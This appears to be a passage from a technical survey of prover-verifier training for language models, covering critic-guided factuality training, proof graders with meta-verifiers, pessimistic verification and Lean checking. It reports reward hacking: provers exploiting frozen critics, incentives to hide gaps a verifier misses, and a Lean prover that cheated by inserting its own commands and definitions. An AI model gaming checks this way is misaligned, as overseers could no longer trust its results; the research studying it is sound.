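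Both models learn by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other. The prover's loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)$$

where $a^+$ is the biography that passed, $a^-$ is the one that failed, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier copy of the prover, and $\beta$ sets how much a change from that copy counts. If the prover is still identical to the copy, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the passing biography twice as likely and the failing one half as likely. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.22. The critic's loss has the same form, with proposals in place of biographies.

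If all ten biographies of a person pass, or all ten fail, there is no pair to learn from. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason to limit how many claims the critic proposes, since few biographies would pass if it proposed too many.

### What a good critic saves

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, one of them false, and a critic names the false one 40% of the time.

| What the tool checks | Checks | Chance of finding the false claim | Checks per false claim found |
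|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| One random claim | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| Eight random claims | 8 | 40% | 20 |
| One claim from the critic | 1 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Four independent proposals from the critic | 4 | 87% | 4.6 |

Checking random claims takes fewer checks per biography than checking every claim, but no fewer per error found. One check chosen by the critic finds as many errors, on average, as eight random ones. The last row is optimistic, because a critic that has named a true claim once may well name it again.

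The critic also affects whether the prover learns anything. Suppose five of the ten biographies contain one such error and the other five are correct, and the tool checks one claim in each. If the tool picks claims at random, it has a 23% chance of finding at least one error. If the critic picks them, the chance is 92%. When the tool finds no errors, all ten biographies pass and there are no pairs to train on. With the critic, two of the flawed biographies fail on average, and the other three pass along with the five correct ones. So some of the preferred biographies are flawed, but training never favours a flawed biography over a correct one.

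A critic that catches 40% of errors on average may still miss some kinds entirely. If it catches 40% of every kind, any error can lower the prover's reward. But if it catches all wrong dates and no wrong job titles, the prover can keep inventing job titles. The argument for training the critic during the game is that once the prover gets the dates right, the critic can earn reward only by finding other kinds of error.

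### Results on biographies

Wu and colleagues tested the provers on 50 new people. Their measure was FactScore, for which a language model splits a text into short factual statements and a program checks each against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, a method that checks every statement during training, and with ArmoRM, a fixed reward model. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

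| Training | True statements | False statements | FactScore | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

FactTune-FS needed 5.7 times as many checks as RLAC. For four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 statements instead of 30, it needed 4.4 times as many. In a similar test on medical conditions, it needed 6.8 times as many, and RLAC scored 0.955 against its 0.945. These counts exclude the computing needed to run and train the critic, so the overall saving depends on how much computing each check takes.

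The gain in accuracy is less certain. The difference in the table is 0.022, and repeated runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B had a standard deviation of about 0.016. Over three of those runs, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, which is better evidence of a real but modest gain. RLAC is still far from its original goal, since its average biography contains three false statements.

Checking less could work better because, as Wu and colleagues point out, splitting a text into statements produces near-duplicates. For example, the splitter may turn one sentence about the performer Aaron Kwok into separate statements that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer. Exhaustive checking then counts much the same claim three times.

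A bigger concern is that FactScore was used both to check claims in training and to measure the final results. This gives RLAC no unfair advantage over FactTune-FS, which also trained on FactScore, but it may exaggerate how much both improved on the untrained model. If FactScore wrongly accepts a certain kind of claim, the prover is rewarded for making such claims in training, and the test then counts them as correct.

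FactScore also doesn't measure whether a true statement is worth making. In an experiment in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The trained model had added true but less relevant statements. With an extra reward for relevance, precision rose by 23.1 points and the answers won 54.4% of comparisons. RLAC's critic looks only for false claims, so its reward doesn't discourage such padding, although the fixed number of sentences limits it.

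Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. They retrained five other factuality methods on one base model and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model on common tests. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that gave long answers. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. The study did not test RLAC and used smaller training budgets than the original papers, so RLAC's gains may well be real, but they need confirmation with a different source of evidence.

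### Who checks the code?

A program can have unlimited possible inputs, so they can't all be checked. Instead, the critic proposes one on which the program might fail. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the task was to resize a drawing canvas, and the prover's program erased the existing picture. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which has no picture to erase. After training, the critic proposed enlarging a filled canvas, which can reveal the bug.

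The tool also needs the correct output for the critic's proposed input. The dataset contained tests but no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, write some, and kept only those that passed the tests. The tool runs both the reference solution and the prover's program on the critic's input, and the prover's program passes if the outputs match.

The outside check for code therefore relies partly on a language model, and one of the two provers started as that same model. GPT-4o wrote the tests used to filter the solutions, and some are faulty. The check is probably least reliable on unusual inputs, which the original tests may not cover and which are the most useful to the critic. If the reference solution has a bug there, the tool rejects a correct program and accepts one with the same bug. When Wu and colleagues replaced the reference solutions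 with ones by GPT-4o, the final average barely changed, from 56.6 to 56.5. So the gains don't seem to depend on the prover and the reference coming from the same model, though both sets of solutions may still share some mistakes.

The table shows averages of nine scores on standard programming tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
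| Fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| The dataset's own tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC beat the best competing method by 0.9 and 0.7 points. It trained on only 2,000 problems, while the competing methods used about 22,000, and it ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for the method that used the dataset's tests. Most of that reduction comes from using fewer problems. RLAC ran about 96 tests per problem, and the other method ran about 357. Wu and colleagues note that tests take little compute to run, so the scores matter more. Training a competing method on the same 2,000 problems would have shown more clearly what the critic contributed.

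### Trained and frozen critics

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When they replaced the tool's verdicts on biographies with random ones, Qwen3-4B's FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. The critic is therefore useless without accurate verdicts. Random verdicts are easy to detect, but a tool with a consistent bias would be more dangerous, because the critic would learn to name whatever the tool wrongly rejects. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories, but critics for fiction would need a standard other than factual accuracy.

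The comparison with a frozen critic is more informative. This critic started from the same model but did not train during the game.

| Critic | True statements | False statements | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained prover) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to a FactScore 0.008 higher than the trained critic did. That is well within the variation between runs, so training the critic made no clear difference on the paper's main measure. Wu and colleagues call the frozen critic's higher score superficial, because the prover achieved it by making fewer claims, and its biographies contained fewer true statements than the untrained model's. But they also contained fewer false statements than with the trained critic, so a user who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer them. The case for training the critic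 rests on the nearly four extra true statements per biography.

Any reward that only penalises errors encourages a model to say less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that overly brief or uninformative answers were a common failure in its experiments, and that there was a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy.

The critics' success rates at finding errors are clearer evidence that the frozen critic became less useful. About 81% of the claims it named eventually turned out to be true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. The frozen critic therefore found errors about 19% of the time. In the test biographies from the frozen-critic run, 18% of all statements were false. If both figures describe the same run, the frozen critic did little better than picking claims at random.

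On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The drop probably wasn't caused by the prover making fewer mistakes, because the prover improved less with the frozen critic (from 91.5% to 92.1% on the HumanEval benchmark) than with the trained one (to 93.3%). Wu and colleagues also found that the frozen critic's tests had become minor variations of earlier ones. The detection rates are stronger evidence than the final scores, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the gap between 92.1% and 93.3% is two problems. Training with GPT-4o's reference solutions and a trained critic also gave 92.1%.

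*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a more dramatic failure with a different kind of critic, which predicts a numerical reward instead of naming a fault. On the number puzzle Game24, the model being trained exploited a frozen critic within a few hundred updates, and giving the critic more training beforehand didn't prevent this. Refitting the critic on the model's latest attempts after every update kept its predictions accurate.

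None of this shows that the critic must keep learning as long as the prover does. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to read those programs and write tests they would fail. They validated the tests using correct solutions from their dataset. They rewarded the test writer for valid tests as well as difficult ones, because rewarding difficulty alone made training unstable. They also kept a record of tests that earlier programs had failed, so that the code writer would not reintroduce old bugs.

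With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the code writer averaged 56.95% on three benchmarks after training in the live game, compared with 56.23% after training on human-annotated tests. The researchers then had the trained test writer produce a fixed set of tests, and a new code writer trained on those averaged 56.75%. With tests from the original, untrained test writer, the average was only 55.40%. Training the test writer therefore helped, but using it live rather than fixing its tests in advance added very little, at least for a small model and a short training run.

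This is compatible with the results from RLAC, whose frozen critic had never trained in the game. Wu and colleagues did not report what happens if the critic trains for a while and then stops. A fixed set of tests is also harder to evade than a fixed critic, because a program that passes them all does handle those inputs.

### Why a verifier needs to see the effects of its own mistakes

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to train a verifier while it is in use. The verifier checks a solution one step at a time, and the prover retries any step the verifier rejects. The prover does not learn. A prover that gets each of ten steps right half the time would solve about one problem in a thousand on its own, but 99% of them with a perfect verifier and up to ten attempts per step.

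Accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because later steps build on the error, while a rejection may only require another attempt. But a verifier that must never accept a wrong step can be very slow to learn. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules for judging steps, one of which is right, and an expert reveals the correct verdict each time. If the verifier follows the majority of the rules that are still possible, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If it must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject a step whenever any remaining rule would reject it. Each wrongful rejection may eliminate only one rule, so the verifier can make up to 1,023 mistakes.

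A wrongful rejection can also do more harm than wasting an attempt, because the prover may abandon a sound approach and try something it would not otherwise have written. Balcan and colleagues compare two ways of training a verifier. In the first, the verifier learns from recordings of a perfect verifier working with the prover. These recordings never show what the prover does after a wrongful rejection, because a perfect verifier never makes one. In the second, the verifier being trained works with the prover, and an expert corrects the verifier's mistakes.

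The proof that this matters uses a prover with a hidden weakness. The prover almost never proposes one particular wrong step, except after a wrongful rejection, when it proposes that step at least half the time. A verifier trained on recordings has probably never seen the step and cannot tell it apart from many unfamiliar steps that are correct. If the verifier rejects unfamiliar steps, it rejects many correct ones, but if it accepts them, it is likely to let a wrong step through after any wrongful rejection.

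The size of the effect depends on the number of training sessions $m$ and on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of possible verifiers, a measure of how varied their verdicts can be. A verifier trained on recordings must either reject a correct step in a constant share of sessions, at least 3/64 in the paper's construction, or accept a wrong step at a rate of order $d/m$. A verifier trained interactively accepts wrong steps at a rate of order $1/m$, apart from logarithmic factors, and rejects correct steps at a rate of order $d/m$. With $d = 100$ and $m = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the verifier would accept wrong steps 1% of the time after training on recordings and 0.01% after interactive training.

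The theorem shows only that such a prover can exist, and real language models may not react to wrongful rejections in this way. The theorem also leaves out the main danger in a verifier game, which is that the prover learns to exploit the verifier. Still, RLAC's critic trains on its own mistakes, since every true claim it wrongly names as a fault becomes a negative example.

If each problem has only a few correct solutions, a stored list of them can replace a human as the expert in the theorem and supply the verdicts, provided that the verifier in training still works with the prover. A written proof usually has far too many valid versions for such a list.

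## Written proofs: training a proof writer and a proof grader in turn

A proof can be written in more valid ways than any stored list can cover, so someone has to read each new one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a verifier to grade proofs, and then trained a prover to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. Mathematicians graded the first proofs, but in the last two rounds of training the models graded all the new ones.

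### Right answers from wrong arguments

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. The method is invalid, since cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but a grader who checked only the final answer would give the 16/64 solution full marks. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept other proofs with obvious flaws.

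Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found the same problem in a stronger model. They had Gemini 3 Pro attempt the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and graded its written solutions by hand. The model could reach correct final answers, but its arguments had so many errors and gaps that it earned only 13 of 42 points.

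Many theorems have no final answer to check an attempt against. When the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the question already states the conclusion, so good and bad attempts end with the same words.

### Training the verifier on human grades

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and favoured olympiads and recent problems that ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its attempts tended to be short and full of mistakes, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds.

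Mathematical experts then graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scored 0. A proof that relied on a published result had to include a proof of that result.

Suppose the problem is to prove that $p^2 - 1$ is divisible by 24 for every prime $p$ above 3, and the prover writes:

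> $p^2 - 1 = (p-1)(p+1)$. Both factors are even, so their product is divisible by 8. One of $p-1$, $p$ and $p+1$ is divisible by 3, and it is not $p$. So the product is divisible by 24.

The conclusion is true, but the product of two even numbers is not always divisible by 8; for example, 2 × 6 = 12. The proof should add that $p-1$ and $p+1$ are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4. An expert might give this proof 0.5.

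The verifier reads the problem and the proof, describes any faults it finds, and ends with a score. Let $e$ be the expert's score and $v$ the verifier's. If the report follows the required layout, the verifier's reward is

$$1 - |v - e|$$

and otherwise it is zero. For the proof above, a score of 0.5 earns 1, while a score of 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

### Checking the checker

This reward doesn't depend on the faults that the verifier describes. The verifier could give the proof 0.5, say the error is in the valid step about divisibility by 3, and still earn the full reward. Such a verifier would be little help to a prover correcting its proof or a person deciding whether to believe the score.

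So the experts also graded some of the verifier's reports as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's reports. If $m$ is the meta-verifier's score, the verifier's reward becomes

$$R_V = (1 - |v - e|)\cdot m$$

again with zero for a badly laid out report. The table shows how this might change the rewards for three reports on the example proof.

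| Fault reported | Verifier's score | Meta-verifier's score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reason for divisibility by 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented fault in the step about 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing reason, treated as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before, though the paper doesn't report how accurate they were. The quality figures also come from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had just been trained to score well on, so part of the rise could be over-optimisation. New human grades would have settled this.

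Wu and Raghunathan (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They used GPT-5.2 as a stand-in meta-verifier while training a small verifier, and found that the meta-verifier had little effect on how well a prover could correct its solutions. The two results are compatible, because only DeepSeek's meta-verifier had learned from expert grades.

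Other groups have made the second check easier or left it out. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives its meta-verifier experts' annotations of a proof, so it only has to compare the reported faults with them, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge from the proof itself whether a fault is real. *ProofVerifier* (2026) uses a right-or-wrong reward based on a large set of human-audited labels, and adds a second model only to judge fluency.

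### The prover's reward

The prover could simply earn the verifier's score. But Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model writes a proof and assesses it in one go, it tends to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily finds faults. They therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The prover writes a proof, followed by a report on it in the same format as the verifier's. If $u$ is the score that the prover gives itself, its reward is

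$$R = 0.76\,v + 0.24\,(1 - |u - v|)\cdot m$$

where $m$ is now the meta-verifier's score for the prover's report. A badly laid out response again earns zero. These are possible rewards for the proof about primes:

| Proof | Prover's report | $v$ | $u$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the gap, and the verifier finds it | Claims to be complete | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Has the gap, and the verifier finds it | Admits the gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
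| Gap repaired | Claims to be complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Has the gap, but the verifier misses it | Claims to be complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Has the gap, but the verifier misses it | Admits the gap | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |

In the first three rows, the prover gets a higher reward for admitting the gap than for hiding it, and the highest reward for repairing it. As intended, it learns to look for faults before it finishes. The last two rows show what happens when the verifier misses the gap. An honest report then lowers the reward, because the formula compares the prover's score with the verifier's score and not with the correct one. The prover's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know", but this is true only of faults that the verifier can find.

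### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the prover improves, its mistakes get subtler and the verifier often misses them. These proofs make good training data for the verifier, but they are also slow for people to grade. At first, Shao and colleagues sped up the work by showing the experts several of the verifier's reports on each proof. They then automated it:

1. The verifier writes many independent reports on the same proof.
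2. For each report that finds a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments. The report counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault.
3. The program looks at the reports with the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no report contains a valid fault, the label is 1. In all other cases the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

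Suppose the verifier notices the missing reason in the proof about primes only 20% of the time, and the rule requires two valid reports out of 16. If the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and every report of the gap gives the proof a score of 0.5, the proof has an 86% chance of getting the right label, an 11% chance of going to an expert or being thrown away, and a 3% chance of being labelled correct. Running a weak verifier many times therefore produces fairly good labels, which the next verifier can train on.

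But if the verifier never notices a fault, all 16 reports would miss it, the proof would get a 1, and the next verifier would learn to accept the same mistake. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures. Their last two rounds used no new human grades, so the only outside check in those rounds was what the models had retained from earlier human grades.

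The prover and verifier are also closely related. In each round, the researchers train the verifier first and start the prover from the verifier's weights. The next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. This lets a single model eventually do both jobs, but Lu and colleagues found that a verifier is less useful the more it resembles the solver.

### Contest results

The trained model's best-known results come from three competitions, where experts graded the proofs that the model had ranked highest.

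| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam is a competition for North American undergraduates, and the best human score that year was 90.

The model used a lot of computing to get these results. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its grading reports, preferring those in which it had found a fault. It wrote a revised proof from each pair, for up to 512 new proofs per iteration. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 gradings or after 16 iterations. If every new proof also gets 64 gradings, a full search takes about half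 a million gradings per problem.

These results show that the whole system works, but not how much the training contributed. Shao and colleagues also compared single attempts on 91 of their own problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, its proofs improved as it revised them up to seven times. However, the final verifier graded both tests, so a prover that had learned to exploit it would also have scored well.

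The expert grades are therefore the better evidence, and they are favourable to the verifier. The proofs that fully solved a contest problem passed all 64 gradings, and the model typically identified the real faults in the others. That is impressive for proofs this difficult, but it covers only 24 problems, all of which were public before the paper came out. The paper does not describe any check for overlap with the training problems.

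### How far is this a game?

DeepSeek's method has the central feature of a verifier game, since the prover trains against the verifier and the verifier then trains on the prover's new proofs. An incorrect proof that the verifier accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. This violates the conditions of Kirchner and colleagues' theorem and rewards the prover for exploiting the verifier's mistakes.

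DeepSeek's prover earns no extra reward for writing a convincing false proof, though. Its training has no sneaky role like the one in OpenAI's algorithm, and no generator rewarded for fooling the verifier, like the one Juneja and colleagues use. The prover writes a convincing false proof only when it fails to write a correct one, or when the false one is easier to produce. The verifier may therefore see few examples of the mistakes that would fool it most badly.

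The closest comparison is OpenAI's score-only experiment, where over-optimisation tended to start later with each round. But OpenAI's verifier learned from an answer key, while DeepSeek's later verifiers learned from labels the models had produced.

DeepSeek's paper doesn't compare the retrained verifier with a frozen one, so it is unclear how much retraining helped. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) show that a frozen verifier can be enough to train a small model. They first trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B to grade each proof from 0 to 7.

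The grader never changed, and it used a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. The scheme listed the steps worth points, common mistakes that earn nothing, and reasons for deductions. The prover's scores on two separate sets of proof problems rose during training. The final model scored 40% on one of them, IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem. A marking scheme makes grading much easier, but writing a good one usually requires a known solution, so the method is hard to apply to an open problem.

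### Practising with a frozen verifier's feedback

A verifier can also help to train a prover without supplying the reward. Wu and Raghunathan's method starts from the observation that a model which cannot find the flaw in a solution often can when it sees a correct one next to it. They use the same model, Qwen3-8B, as teacher and student. The teacher reads the problem, the attempted solution and a reference solution, and the student reads only the first two. The student learns to produce the same feedback as the teacher:

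$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$$

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities for each next token are from the teacher's. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, comes from reinforcement learning that rewards a correct verdict on whether the final answer is right. Neither term requires a person to grade the feedback.

Wu and Raghunathan tested this on mathematics problems with final answers. On the "Hard" set, the untrained model succeeded occasionally but less than 20% of the time, and on the "Hardest" set it had failed in all 32 attempts. The prover wrote a solution and revised it in response to feedback for up to 20 rounds or until the verifier accepted it. Its final accuracy on the Hard set was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. Training the verifier only on verdicts helped much less. The untrained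 verifier's scores kept rising over the rounds while accuracy stayed the same, so a prover can move towards solutions that merely look better even when its weights don't change.

They then froze the trained verifier and trained the prover inside this loop. The prover had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving.

| First attempt, without a verifier | Hard | Hardest |
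|---|---|---|
| Before training in the loop | 36.7% | 10.7% |
| After training in the loop | 47.7% | 14.7% |

These are relative gains of 30% and 37%, while the same amount of extra ordinary training produced no gain. The gains are surprising because the reward depended on the solution at the end of the loop, so the prover could have left its first attempts as they were and relied on the feedback to correct them.

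About four-fifths of this gain seems to come from practice at revising solutions, which did not require a better verifier. Averaged over the two sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the prover gave itself feedback. The trained verifier mattered more when feedback was also available during the test. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with self-feedback.

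This method avoids the main danger of a verifier game. The reward comes from the answer key, so a prover that persuades the verifier to accept a wrong answer earns nothing. Because it relies on an answer key, the method doesn't yet solve the problem of written proofs. A reference proof could replace the reference solution when training the verifier, but the prover would still need a reward for its final proof. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method extends beyond tasks like theirs.

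### Rejecting a proof for a single fault

How a developer combines several gradings of a proof can matter as much as how well the verifier was trained. Huang and colleagues propose pessimistic verification, in which a model checks a proof several times and a single reported fault is enough to reject it.

This is because checks rarely find subtle errors. Suppose a verifier notices a certain error in 30% of its checks and wrongly objects to a correct proof in 2% of them. With seven checks, a majority vote would reject the flawed proof only 13% of the time, while the pessimistic rule would reject it 92% of the time. But the pessimistic rule would accept the correct proof only 87% of the time, while a majority vote would almost always accept it. These figures assume that the checks are independent, which is optimistic for repeated runs of one model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, majority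 voting barely improved on a single check, while the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added more checks.

In their best version, the model also checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. This catches obvious errors with little compute and reserves close reading for proofs that pass the earlier checks. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of flawed proofs with a single check and 82% with up to seven checks of this kind, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

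Mistakes by the human graders explain some of that fall. Huang and colleagues read a sample of proofs that the graders had marked as correct and the models had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed, nine to a minor one, and two were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 were baseless, so a strict rule needs a fairly strong verifier. The missed errors are also a concern for schemes such as DeepSeek's, which use human grades as the original standard.

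The method also helped with solving problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points on the 2025 IMO, 17 when it revised its solutions after repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the progressive version, which also used fewer tokens. The exam has only six problems, so a difference of a few points could be luck, and the score on one problem fell from 6 to 4.

DeepSeek's search is even stricter, because it looks for a proof that passes all 64 gradings. If the verifier wrongly rejected a correct proof just 1% of the time, that proof would pass all 64 only about half the time. This may be one reason the meta-verifier is useful, since it trains the verifier not to report faults that don't exist. But a proof whose error the verifier detects only 5% of the time would still pass all 64 gradings about 4% of the time, and a search through hundreds of such proofs might well find one that passes.

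Huang and colleagues suggest using pessimistic verification in training but did not test it. The method would make rare weaknesses in the verifier harder to exploit, but it would not help with errors the verifier never notices. A prover would also learn to avoid whatever triggers false objections.

### What Lean replaces and what it leaves

If the prover writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, Lean's checking program can replace the learned verifier for the steps of the proof. Repeated attempts and confident prose don't make the program more likely to accept a wrong step. It had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, but it is still far more reliable than any model that reads English.

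The program checks the theorem as written in the file, so someone still has to decide whether it is the theorem the author meant. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

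That mistake is harmless in one sense, because nobody can prove the false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) attains its maximum. One faulty translation leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false. Another is so weak that it is trivially true. A prover rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could easily earn reward on the second translation without proving the original theorem.

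Provers have exploited Lean in practice. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the reward program checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the prover could edit everything around the theorem. The prover learned to cheat by adding its own commands and definitions. The researchers wrote a stricter program to inspect the files and resumed training from an earlier point, and the cheating largely disappeared. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index Reservoir, guards against similar tricks by checking a proof against a separate statement file and a list of permitted assumptions. This stops the prover from changing the statement, but a person or a model still has to write the correct statement.

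Translating a proof from ordinary language into Lean can hide its mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs one step at a time. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases it had quietly corrected the student's error because the Lean version would not compile otherwise. A translator could likewise supply the missing reason in the proof about primes, and Lean would then accept an argument that the prover never wrote.

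Some systems use a learned judge to catch this. *FaithSieve* (2026) prompts a language model to score how well a Lean statement matches the original step in its objects, direction of implication and role in the argument. It accepts the translation only if the total score and the most important individual scores are high enough. Comparing two statements is probably easier than checking a whole proof, but a prover trained against this judge could still learn to exploit it, as it could with any other judge.

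The results of late 2026 show how much this last step matters. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. OpenAI withdrew them because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake that Lean would catch.

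Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a certain logic problem must be. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower algorithm than its paper does, but still one fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem, but AI models compared the formal statement with the printed one, and Anthropic knew of no person who had checked the formal statement. A learned judge therefore still had a role, but a much smaller one than reading the whole proof.

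This part is manageable when the statement is short. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to about 13 million lines of Lean, but a mathematician can read the statement of the theorem in a minute. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and a Xena post estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. Its author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that the proof existed.

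### What laboratories have disclosed

DeepSeek has published its formulas, prompts and model but not its training data, and Qu and colleagues note that the missing data makes the work difficult to reproduce. They also write that the training behind the proprietary systems with gold-level results remains largely undisclosed.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) is typical of the other companies' statements. In February, OpenAI gave an internal model ten research problems with unpublished solutions. It believed at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. OpenAI said it was training the model with a focus on rigour but did not say how it scored rigour during training. The post therefore does little to settle what the reported "universal verifier" was.

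According to the post, OpenAI passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, partly to verify them, and people chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The company first thought its proof of the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians.

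## Human-written examples as the standard: a verifier that tells model text from human text

A story, unlike a proof, has no correct verdict for an expert to find, so a designer can use the many stories that people admire as the standard. The verifier learns to tell human work from the prover's, and the prover earns reward when the verifier mistakes its work for a human's. Nobody has to grade the stories, because the researchers already know who wrote each one.

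The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network generates samples, such as pictures, and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. In a verifier game, the discriminator is the verifier. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon extended adversarial training to reinforcement learning, so that a model could learn to act like an expert from examples of the expert's behaviour, which is called adversarial imitation.

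### One update of each player

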